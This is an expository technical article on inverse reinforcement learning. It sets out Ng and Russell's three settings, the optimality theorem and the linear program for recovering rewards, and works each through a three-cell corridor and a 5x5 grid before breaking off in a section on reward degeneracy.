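# The three standard settings of inverse reinforcement learning: known policy or demonstrations, finite or infinite state space

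## The problem, and what each of the three settings assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward function and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. In IRL, the observed agent is called the expert, whether it is a driver, a helicopter pilot, a foraging bee or another program.

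Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. The first assumes a finite set of situations and complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour. The second also assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour but allows infinitely many situations. The third uses only a finite set of recordings of the expert. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still introduce the subject along these lines, beginning with a fully specified expert and then moving to "execution traces".

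### Markov decision processes

All three algorithms model sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$. A reward is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step it lies in the future. Ng and Russell used the simplest form of reward, $R(s)$, which depends only on the state. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) also lists rewards that depend on the action, or on the action and the next state.

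As an example, suppose an agent moves in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. In each cell it can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 3 and 0 in the other cells, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Moves never fail, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in every state. "Always step right" is a policy. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state $s$ onward when the agent follows policy $\pi$. There is no need to add up an infinite series to find it, because the value of a state equals the state's own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

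$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation. The agent stays in cell 3, so $V(3) = 1 + 0.9\,V(3)$, which gives $V(3) = 10$. Cell 2 leads to cell 3 and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cell 1 leads to cell 2 and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The Q-function puts a price on a single deviation. It is the expected discounted sum from taking some action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards:

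$$Q^\pi(s, a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Stepping left once from cell 3 and then going back yields 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10. From cell 2 a step to the left yields 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 against 9, and from cell 1, where the agent bumps into the wall, it also yields 7.29, against 8.1. No single deviation pays in any cell. A policy is optimal exactly when this holds, as Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out: in every state the policy's action has to be one that maximises $Q^\pi(s, a)$. The values of an optimal policy satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, in which the best action takes the place of the policy's action:

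$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

### Taking the reward away

In the inverse problem, the observer does not know $R$ but still knows the three cells, the effect of each step and the discount factor, and also knows that the expert steps right everywhere. The task is to find three numbers $R(1)$, $R(2)$, $R(3)$ that make this behaviour optimal. The values 0, 0, 1 work, but so do three zeros, which make every policy optimal. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards that all fit.

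In Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, as Choi and Kim quote it, the observer starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must then determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The MDP version drops the sensory inputs because the agent in an MDP sees the true state. Choi and Kim thought this assumption too strong for many real agents and extended the theory to experts with limited senses. Russell began with measurements, which are something like recordings, so the completely known policy that most expositions now start with looks like a later simplification of the original problem.

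Researchers sometimes infer a reward instead of just copying the behaviour because the reward is itself the object of study. The McGill slides give the examples of bee foraging and birdsong, where a biologist wants to know what the animal is trying to achieve. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) adds the modelling of other agents, friendly or hostile, and decisions under an uncertain cost, such as whether the gain from rebalancing a portfolio justifies the transaction costs.

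The more common motive is that a reward remains valid after changes that make a copied policy suboptimal. Suppose a new passage in the corridor lets the agent step left from cell 1 straight to cell 3. An imitator that learned "always step right" still walks through cell 2 and collects 8.1. An agent that learned the reward works out a new policy, steps left and collects 0.9 × 10 = 9. Arora and Doshi make the same argument for changes as slight as a different level of noise in the transitions. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The traffic differs each time, so a car that repeated a recorded drive move for move would soon be in trouble. They describe the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and acknowledge that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes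 this. Slides from Brown University (2024) mention another kind of transfer, pursuing the same reward on different hardware. In the best-known success of this kind, described by Arora and Doshi, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

The argument from transfer depends on the quality of the recovered reward. Setting all three rewards to zero also explains the expert's behavior in the corridor, but it would give an agent no reason to take the passage, or to move at all. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, but they warn that it may not recover the expert's reward.

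### The three settings side by side

Ng and Russell's three settings differ in more ways than their labels show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, covers each setting's assumptions in turn. The table below combines his account with the 2000 paper's abstract and Choi and Kim's restatement of the algorithms.

| | Finite states, known policy | Infinite states, known policy | Infinite states, demonstrations only |
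|---|---|---|---|
| State space | Finite and small enough to list | Continuous, or too large to list | Continuous, or too large to list |
| What the observer has of the expert | The action in every state | The action in any state the observer picks | A finite set of recorded trajectories |
| Dynamics | Full transition probabilities | A transition model | A simulator, and a way to find an optimal policy for any candidate reward |
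| Form of the reward | A table with one number per state | A weighted sum of known features | A weighted sum of known features |
| Where the expert has to be optimal | In every state | In every state, though the algorithm checks only a sample of them | On average from the start state |

The form of the reward follows from the state space. In the corridor a table of three numbers describes any reward there could be. A car's position and speed take infinitely many values and no table can hold them, so the observer picks some features, which are known functions of the state, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

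$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th of $d$ features and $\alpha_i$ is its weight.

For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The unknowns are then the $d$ weights. If the chosen features cannot express the true reward, the algorithm cannot recover it, however good the data.

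#### What it means to know a policy

In the known-policy setting, the observer knows the expert's action, or action probabilities, in every state, including states the expert never visits. This assumes more than long observation of the expert could provide, since observation only shows what the expert does in the states it visits.

Kamoutsi and colleagues distinguish between knowing the full policy, being able to query the expert at each state, and having a fixed set of demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) formalises querying as an oracle that returns an action drawn from the expert's policy for any state and time step the observer names. In a small finite world, if the expert never randomises and its choices do not depend on the time, the observer can soon learn the complete policy, after three queries in the corridor. An expert who randomises requires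 more queries, because the observer has to estimate probabilities from repeated draws. In a continuous world, no number of queries covers every state, so a known policy has to be a formula or a program, such as control software that the observer can run on any input.

Demonstrations give the observer less information than a full policy because they show only what the expert does in the states it visits. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. They point out that nobody has written down a driver's response to every contingency, but there are public datasets of real cars on entry ramps.

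#### Where the expert has to be optimal

The last row of the table changes which rewards count as answers. Suppose the corridor's expert starts in cell 3 and stays there, but would step left if placed in cell 1 or cell 2. Under the reward 0, 0, 1, it collects 10 from cell 3, the most any policy can. From cell 2 it would collect nothing, whereas stepping right would yield 9. The reward 0, 0, 1 therefore counts as an answer if the observer requires optimality only from the start state, but not if the observer requires it in every state.

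The stricter demand makes sense only when the policy is known, because the observer can then see what the expert would do in cell 2. A demonstration that begins in cell 3 never shows cell 2. Lazzati and colleagues adopt the weaker demand in their definition and remark that earlier theoretical work was more restrictive, since it assumed that the expert's policy is defined in every state. Assuming a single start state is not much of a limitation. Vaidyanath notes that if the expert can begin in several states, one can add an artificial start state that leads to each with the right probability.

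#### What "demonstrations only" leaves in place

The phrase "demonstrations only" describes what the observer has of the expert, but the observer may also have other resources. According to Vaidyanath, the observer in Ng and Russell's version does not need the transition probabilities but must be able to simulate trajectories under any policy and find an optimal policy under any reward.

The algorithm needs both because it looks for a reward under which the expert's recordings earn more, from the start state, than rival policies do. The first rival is a random policy. Each later one is the optimal policy for the latest candidate reward, so every round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm then uses the simulator to find out what the rival earns. Abbeel and Ng's method also needs a solver. Kamoutsi and colleagues regard this as a serious burden in continuous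 spaces, where solving the forward problem even once is hard and takes a lot of computation.

Other papers assume still more. Choi and Kim say in a footnote that they take the transition function as known even when the expert is given only through trajectories, and Arora and Doshi's diagram of the classical IRL process includes fully known transition probabilities among the inputs. Conversely, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) handles unknown dynamics in a continuous space, but Kamoutsi and colleagues count it among the papers that take the expert's policy as fully known. Assumptions about the dynamics and about the expert can vary separately, so knowing one gives little clue to the other.

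### Two questions and four cases

Apart from the dynamics, the three settings differ in whether the observer can list the states and whether it knows the policy everywhere or only along recorded paths. These two distinctions give four possible cases, and the standard settings cover three. In the first, the observer can list the states and knows the policy, as in a small gridworld with a computed optimal policy. In the second, it knows the policy but can't list the states, as with control software for a simulated car. In the third, it can't list the states and has only demonstrations, such as recordings of human drivers. None of the three settings covers the remaining case, in which the observer can list the states but has only demonstrations.

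The omission is mostly a matter of labelling, because the trajectory algorithm can also run on a finite MDP. The abstract of the 2000 paper specifies a finite state space for one of the two known-policy algorithms and a potentially infinite one for the other, but specifies neither for the trajectory algorithm. That algorithm works with features, and if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the weights form a reward table.

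Later researchers have studied this fourth case at length. Abbeel and Ng define their MDP with a finite set of states and assume access only to sampled trajectories from the expert. One of their experiments uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. The agent tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but each action has a 30 per cent chance of failing and causing a random move instead. The reward is constant within each block of 16 by 16 cells, so 64 weights describe it completely, and most of them are zero. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of IRL also uses an MDP with finitely many states and allows either a policy or a set of trajectories as input.

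Even when the state space is finite, demonstrations can leave part of the expert's policy unknown. One method that Abbeel and Ng used for comparison repeats the expert's action wherever it has seen the expert act and chooses at random everywhere else. It needs the random choice because the recordings don't cover every state, even on a grid whose cells could all be listed. Lazzati and colleagues met the same difficulty in theory. Even in finite MDPs, their notion of how well a reward agrees with an expert needed a separate "robust" version for an observer who has a fixed batch of data and cannot explore, because such a batch covers only part of the space.

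In practice, the boundary between the finite and infinite settings depends on whether the states can be listed. In the 128 by 128 grid, a full table of transition probabilities for one action has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, about 268 million. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which can take 100 positions, has a finite number of states, $10^{14}$, but a table with one reward per state would fill some 800 terabytes at eight bytes an entry. The observer therefore has to describe the reward by features and check the expert's optimality at a sample of states, as in a continuous space. Ng and Russell wrote of "a potentially infinite state space", and Vaidyanath, as well as Choi and Kim, present the step to features as a response to large state spaces, infinite or not.

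Features make a single reward compact to describe, but features alone do not make it practical to learn the full set of fitting rewards when the state space is large. Lazzati and colleagues report that when neither the policy nor the dynamics are known and an oracle supplies samples of both, existing algorithms can estimate this set with a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. That is manageable for a few hundred states, but for the robot arm the square is $10^{28}$. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the set efficiently in large or continuous spaces, even when the reward and the transitions are both linear in known features.

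Choi and Kim make only one of the two distinctions. They divide IRL into the case where the expert's policy is given explicitly and the case where it is implicit in trajectories. They treat the size of the state space as a matter of technique, introducing features alongside trajectories as a tool for large problems. This has some justification, because the observer's information about the expert limits what anyone could infer, even with unlimited computing power, while the number of states seems at first to affect only the amount of computation. But the result of Lazzati and colleagues blurs that contrast, since an observer who has to sample the expert's choices also needs more data when the state space is large. When the observer has the complete policy and the states can be listed, neither difficulty arises, and the inverse problem reduces to a finite set of linear inequalities in the rewards.

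## A finite state space with a known optimal policy

The inequalities come from a theorem in Ng and Russell's paper that describes every reward under which a given policy is optimal. The proof uses little more than the Bellman equation. Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, so Ng and Russell chose among these rewards by solving a linear program, that is, by maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities.

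### The optimality theorem

Suppose there are $n$ states and $k$ actions. The unknown rewards form a column $R$ of $n$ numbers, and the values of the states under the expert's policy form a column $V$. Each action $a$ has a transition matrix $P_a$, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the probability that the action leads from state $i$ to state $j$. Multiplying $P_a$ by $V$ gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state if the agent takes action $a$.

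Ng and Russell stated the theorem for an expert who takes the same action, $a_1$, in every state. That sounds restrictive, but Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, points out that the observer can renumber the actions so that the expert's choice always comes first. If the expert goes up in one cell and right in another, the matrix $P_{a_1}$ takes its row for the one cell from "up" and its row for the other from "right". It is simply the transition matrix of the expert's policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

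$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in each of the $n$ rows.

The proof begins by expressing the values through the rewards. For all states at once, the Bellman equation of the expert's policy is

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})V = R$, and therefore

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

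The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the series $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, which also shows what it means. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ by an expert who starts in state $i$, with later visits discounted. In the three-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an expert who always steps right, the matrix is

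$$(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{right}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for an expert who starts in cell 1. The expert spends one step there, one step in cell 2 (0.9 after discounting), and every later step in cell 3 (8.1 in total after discounting).

The next step compares actions. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when $Q(s, a_1) \ge Q(s, a)$ for every state and action, or in full:

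$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1) V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) V(s')$$

The reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, so it appears on both sides and cancels (Songhwai Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides). Dividing by $\gamma$ leaves $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$, which means the expert's action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the theorem. Each step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

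The proof needs to consider only single deviations, after which the agent returns to the expert's policy. If no single deviation increases the value, then $V \ge R + \gamma P' V$ holds for the transition matrix $P'$ of any other policy. Substituting this inequality repeatedly into its own right-hand side gives $V \ge R + \gamma P' R + \gamma^2 P'^2 R + \dots$, and the sum on the right is the other policy's value. Conversely, if a deviation increases the value in some state, a policy that always makes that deviation there does better than the expert's.

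Choi and Kim prove the theorem for rewards that also depend on the action. The immediate rewards then no longer cancel, and the condition becomes

$$R_{a_1} - R_a + \gamma (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R_{a_1} \ge 0$$

where $R_a$ lists the rewards for taking action $a$ in each state. If the reward ignores the action, the first two terms cancel and Ng and Russell's condition remains, multiplied by $\gamma$. The general form has $nk$ unknowns instead of $n$, and it makes empty explanations easy. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else satisfies it for every possible policy.

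### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Even when rewards depend only on states, the inequalities have useless solutions. Juneja (2020) notes that any constant reward satisfies them. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward, but Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this hardly helps because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify.

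Ng and Russell added two preferences. They looked for the reward that maximizes the sum, over all states, of the difference in quality between the expert's action and the next best one. They also preferred small rewards, so they subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this kind of penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states, and that the program needs a limit on the size of the rewards because the differences could otherwise grow without end.

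To write the program down, let $F_{a,i}$ be row $i$ of the matrix $(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$. The product $F_{a,i}R$ is then the gap between the expert's action and action $a$ in state $i$, measured in the value of the next state. In the notation of Komanduru and Honorio, the program is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \neq a_1} F_{a,i} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_i|$$

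subject to $F_{a,i}R \ge 0$ for every state $i$ and every other action $a$, and $|R_i| \le R_{\max}$ for every state.

#### Why this is a linear program

Juneja asks how this can be a linear program when the objective has a minimum inside a maximisation. The answer is a standard device. Introduce an extra variable $t_i$ for each state and require it to be no larger than any of the gaps in that state. Introduce another variable $u_i$ for the absolute reward. The program then becomes: maximise

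$$\sum_i t_i - \lambda \sum_i u_i$$

subject to

$$t_i \le F_{a,i} R, \qquad F_{a,i}R \ge 0, \qquad -u_i \le R_i \le u_i, \qquad -R_{\max} \le R_i \le R_{\max}$$

The objective and constraints are all linear. Maximising the objective raises each $t_i$ to the smallest gap in its state, which is the minimum in the original objective, and the penalty lowers each $u_i$ to $|R_i|$. This works only because the minimum enters the objective with a plus sign and the absolute values with a minus sign. If the signs were reversed, $t_i$ could fall without limit and $u_i$ could rise without limit.

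#### How the program grows

This version has $3n$ variables and $2n(k+1)$ inequalities. The corridor needs 9 variables and 18 inequalities, and a 5×5 grid with four actions needs 75 variables and 250 inequalities, both of which are tiny problems for a modern solver.

Memory becomes a problem before the number of inequalities does. Each gap can depend on the reward of every state the expert might reach, so storing the gaps takes up to $n^2(k-1)$ coefficients. For the 128 by 128 grid that Abbeel and Ng used, with four actions, that is about 805 million numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each. An observer can avoid this by treating the values $V$ as unknowns alongside the rewards and adding the Bellman equation $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$ as $n$ linear equations. The gap in state $i$ is then row $i$ of $(P_{a_1} - P_a)V$, which involves only the few cells next to cell $i$. This also avoids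 inverting a matrix.

#### The smallest gap or the sum of gaps

Choi and Kim changed the objective to add up the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the gap to the next best action. They explain in a footnote that this was more successful, because the minimum gap may fail when several policies are optimal. Parr also sums over all the alternatives.

The minimum can fail if the agent in the corridor has a second button that does exactly the same as "right". In every cell, the best alternative to the expert's action is then the duplicate button, and the gap to it is zero whatever the rewards are, so the first half of Ng and Russell's objective is zero too. Only the penalty remains, and the program returns the zero reward for every positive $\lambda$. Under Choi and Kim's objective, the duplicate adds nothing and the gaps to "left" still count, so the answer is the same as without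 the second button.

Exact duplicates are more common than this example suggests. In the corner of a grid, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is. If the expert stays in the corner by moving into one wall, moving into the other is just as good under any reward.

The sum also has a drawback, because it gives equal weight to widening the gap to a much worse action and widening the gap to a nearly optimal one by the same amount. The comparison with the nearly optimal action is the one that shows what the expert cares about. With only two actions, as in the original corridor, the two objectives are the same.

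### The corridor worked in full

Take the corridor again, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an expert who always steps right, and let the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The transition matrices are

$$P_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtract the second from the first and multiply by the matrix of discounted visits:

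$$\begin{pmatrix} -1&1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&-1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.1 & 0.9 \\ -1 & -0.9 & 1.9 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row gives the gap in one cell, and all three have to be at least zero:

- cell 1: $-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$
- cell 2: $-R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3$
- cell 3: $R_3 - R_2$

The reward 0, 0, 1 gives gaps of 0.9, 1.9 and 1. Multiplying them by $\gamma$ gives 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9, which are the differences between the Q-values calculated earlier for this corridor.

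There is only one alternative action in each cell, so the smallest gap is the only gap, and the objective is the sum of the three expressions minus the penalty:

$$-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3 - \lambda\left(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|\right)$$

Leave the three inequalities aside for a moment and choose each reward separately. Raising $R_3$ by one unit adds 3.8 and costs $\lambda$, so $R_3$ should be 1 as long as $\lambda$ is below 3.8, and 0 after that. Lowering $R_1$ by one unit adds 2 and also costs $\lambda$, so $R_1$ should be −1 until $\lambda$ reaches 2. For $R_2$ the turning point is 1.8. The resulting rewards all satisfy the inequalities, so they solve the full program too:

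| $\lambda$ | Reward ($R_1, R_2, R_3$) | Gaps in cells 1, 2, 3 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1.8, 3.8, 2 | $7.6 - 3\lambda$ |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.9, 2.9, 1 | $5.8 - 2\lambda$ |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | $3.8 - \lambda$ |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The answer isn't unique exactly at a turning point. At $\lambda = 2$, for instance, any $R_1$ between −1 and 0 gives the same objective value, so the solver determines which one is returned.

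The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) in the table describe the same preferences, although the first has one non-zero entry and the second has three. Doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 in every cell produces (−1, −1, 1), and neither operation changes which policy is best. The reward (−1, 0, 1) describes different preferences, since it makes cell 1 worse than cell 2.

### Setting the penalty

Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell observed a critical value $\lambda_0$, above which the program returns the zero reward and below which the reward is bounded away from zero. They recommended a $\lambda$ just under $\lambda_0$, which gives the simplest reward that still explains the behaviour. In the corridor, $\lambda_0$ is 3.8, and for any $\lambda$ between 2 and 3.8 the program returns (0, 0, 1), the reward the corridor's expert was given at the start.

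The reward jumps to zero because doubling all the rewards doubles both the gaps and the penalty. If a pattern of rewards gains more from the gaps than it loses to the penalty, the program enlarges it until some entry hits the bound, and if it loses more, the program shrinks it to zero. An intermediate size is optimal only at exactly $\lambda_0$, where every size gives the same objective value. Because of this scaling, changing $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the optimal rewards by ten and doesn't change the critical values of $\lambda$.

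$\lambda_0$ is the largest ratio of summed gaps to summed absolute rewards that any admissible reward can reach, so one extra linear program can compute it without trial and error. This program drops the penalty, requires the absolute rewards to add up to at most 1, and maximises the summed gaps. In the corridor, the maximum is 3.8, reached by the reward (0, 0, 1).

A value of $\lambda$ that works in one problem is a poor guide to the value needed in another. For a general discount factor, the three turning points in the corridor are $2\gamma$, 2 and $2 + 2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ they are 0.4, 2 and 2.4, so the range of $\lambda$ that returns (0, 0, 1) has a width of 0.4, compared with 1.8 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The turning points also depend on how the gap is defined. Choi and Kim measure gaps in Q-values, which are $\gamma$ times the gaps used here, and on that scale the turning points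 for $\gamma = 0.9$ are 1.62, 1.8 and 3.42. Someone who copies $\lambda = 3.5$ from the convention used here into theirs gets the zero reward and may wrongly conclude that the method has failed.

The advice to stay just below $\lambda_0$ assumes that the true reward is simple. Suppose the corridor's expert really has the reward (−1, 0, 1), perhaps because cell 1 is wet. The expert still steps right everywhere, so the program with $\lambda = 3.7$ still returns (0, 0, 1). The penalty favours simple rewards, which is a reasonable default when the observer expects a single goal but a poor one when the expert has many small aversions.

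#### A version without a penalty weight

Komanduru and Honorio avoid choosing $\lambda$ by requiring every gap to be at least 1 and minimising the sum of the absolute rewards. The number 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying the rewards by a constant multiplies the gaps by the same constant. The zero reward violates these inequalities, so the program cannot return it.

In the corridor, the smallest reward of this kind is (−0.1, 0, 1), which gives gaps of 1, 2 and 1. The reward (0, 0, 1) leaves a gap of only 0.9 in cell 1. Raising $R_3$ to 1.11 would fix that but add 0.11 to the size of the reward, while lowering $R_1$ to −0.1 adds only 0.1. The program's solution therefore includes a small penalty for cell 1 that isn't in the expert's original reward. Requiring the same minimum gap everywhere can add small rewards whose only function is to reach that minimum.

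The method also needs a reward that makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative in every state. Komanduru and Honorio assume such a reward exists, and they exclude alternatives that have the same effects as the expert's action. The duplicate button breaks the assumption because its gap is always zero. The program requires a gap of at least 1, so it has no solution until the observer deletes the duplicate.

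### The 5×5 grid experiment

Ng and Russell tried the linear program on a grid of 25 cells. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a set of re-implementations by Shaz-5, describes the set-up. The agent starts in the lower-left cell and travels to the upper-right one, which is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it. As in Abbeel and Ng's larger grid, each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction instead.

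The true reward is non-zero in only one of the 25 cells, as noted in a caption in The Gradient, so a preference for sparse rewards is appropriate here. Ng and Russell ran the program with different penalties, and the recovered reward became simpler as $\lambda$ increased.

The grid, unlike the corridor, has cells where two actions are equally good. On the diagonal between the start and the goal, going up is as good as going right because the grid is symmetric about that diagonal, but the expert's policy must specify one of them. If it specifies right, the gap between "right" and "up" is zero under the true reward, and a program that maximizes the gaps can widen this one by making the cell on the right slightly more attractive than the cell above. The recovered reward then represents the expert's arbitrary choice as a preference. A small $\lambda$ allows such additions, while a larger one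 removes those that increase the gaps by less than they increase the penalty. This is probably part of why the higher penalty gave a cleaner result.

The random moves affect the gaps too. If the random direction doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, it contributes the same amount to $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$. That contribution cancels when they are subtracted, leaving 70 per cent of the difference between the intended moves. The values of the states also change, since the expert now takes longer to reach the goal and doesn't always stay near it. With the same noise in the three-cell corridor, where a random move goes left or right with equal chance, the turning points fall from 1.8, 2 and 3.8 to about 0.98, 1.77 and 2.76. The sequence of solutions stays the same, but a penalty of 3 now gives zero instead of (0, 0, 1).

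Others have repeated the grid experiment. Shaz-5 gives a qualitative report that the recovered reward closely approximated the true one. Matthew Alger's code collection, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contains a script that uses the same grid size and noise with a discount factor of 0.2 and plots the true and recovered rewards side by side.

Side-by-side plots are convincing here because the experimenters chose the true reward. With a real expert there is no true reward to plot, so the observer has to judge the recovered reward by other means.

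### Checking the answer

In this setting the observer can test a recovered reward completely. All the quantities in the theorem are known, and there are only $n(k-1)$ inequalities, 75 of them in the 5×5 grid. The test takes three steps:

1. Solve $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})V = R$ for the values of the expert's policy under the recovered reward.
2. For every state and every other action, compute the gap $(P_{a_1} - P_a)V$.
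3. Look for negative gaps, allowing for rounding errors in the solver.

If no gap is negative, the expert's policy is provably optimal under this reward in every state. A negative gap means that the expert could get more reward by taking the alternative action in that state. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0) places the corridor's goal in the middle cell and gives gaps of 0.1, −0.9 and −1 in cells 1, 2 and 3. This reward is consistent with the expert stepping right from cell 1, but not with it staying in cell 3, where an agent maximizing this reward would step back to cell 2. Staying in cell 3 also makes the gap in cell 2 negative, because after stepping right the expert never collects the reward again. If the expert always returned to the middle, stepping left or right from cell 2 would be equally good.

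This test is more reliable than computing an optimal policy for the recovered reward and comparing it with the expert's. On the diagonal of the grid, a planner may go up where the expert goes right, even though both moves are optimal under the true reward. The comparison would count that as an error, but the inequality still holds, with a gap of zero.

The linear program imposes the inequalities for the transition matrices it receives, which can be wrong, so its reward may still violate them under the true transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio tested this on 30 random problems with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 with 7 of each. They computed rewards from transition probabilities estimated from samples, then checked every inequality with the true probabilities. The success rate of their own method rose to nearly 100 per cent with enough samples. Ng and Russell's program did far worse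 on the same estimates, often returning a reward under which the expert's policy was not optimal. Its inequalities allow gaps of zero, which the slightest estimation error can turn negative, while Komanduru and Honorio's method requires gaps of at least 1, which leaves some room for error.

With exact transition matrices, a negative gap points to a mistake in the calculation, such as a transposed matrix or actions listed in the wrong order. The test requires solving one system of linear equations and doing some multiplications, which takes far less computation than solving the program.

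Zero and every other constant reward pass the test with all gaps equal to zero, but they are useless. The observer should therefore also compare the size of the gaps with the size of the rewards. If every gap is zero, $\lambda$ may have been too high, in which case a lower value will give a reward that separates the actions. If the result is zero however small $\lambda$ is, duplicate actions may have cancelled the objective, which can be checked with Choi and Kim's sum.

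Sometimes only constant rewards make the expert's policy optimal. This happens with two cells and an expert who always moves to the other one. Optimality in cell 1 requires $V(2) \ge V(1)$, and optimality in cell 2 requires $V(1) \ge V(2)$, so the two values are equal, and therefore the two rewards are too. Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no non-zero reward fits. That class is empty for rewards on states, because constant rewards always fit, so this example is as close to it as possible. The linear program returns zero for every positive $\lambda$, with either objective, and does not report an error. Here, the zero means that no reward that depends on the state alone gives the expert a reason to move.

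## Why a complete policy still fits many rewards

The linear program returns one reward, but infinitely many others satisfy the same inequalities. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists this degeneracy as a key issue in all three settings, including the two in which the observer has the entire policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to 1964, before IRL, when Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control policies.

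### Where the surplus rewards come from

The zero reward, added constants and positive rescaling account for some of the extra rewards that fit the policy, as in the linear program. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward in every state raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ in the corridor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

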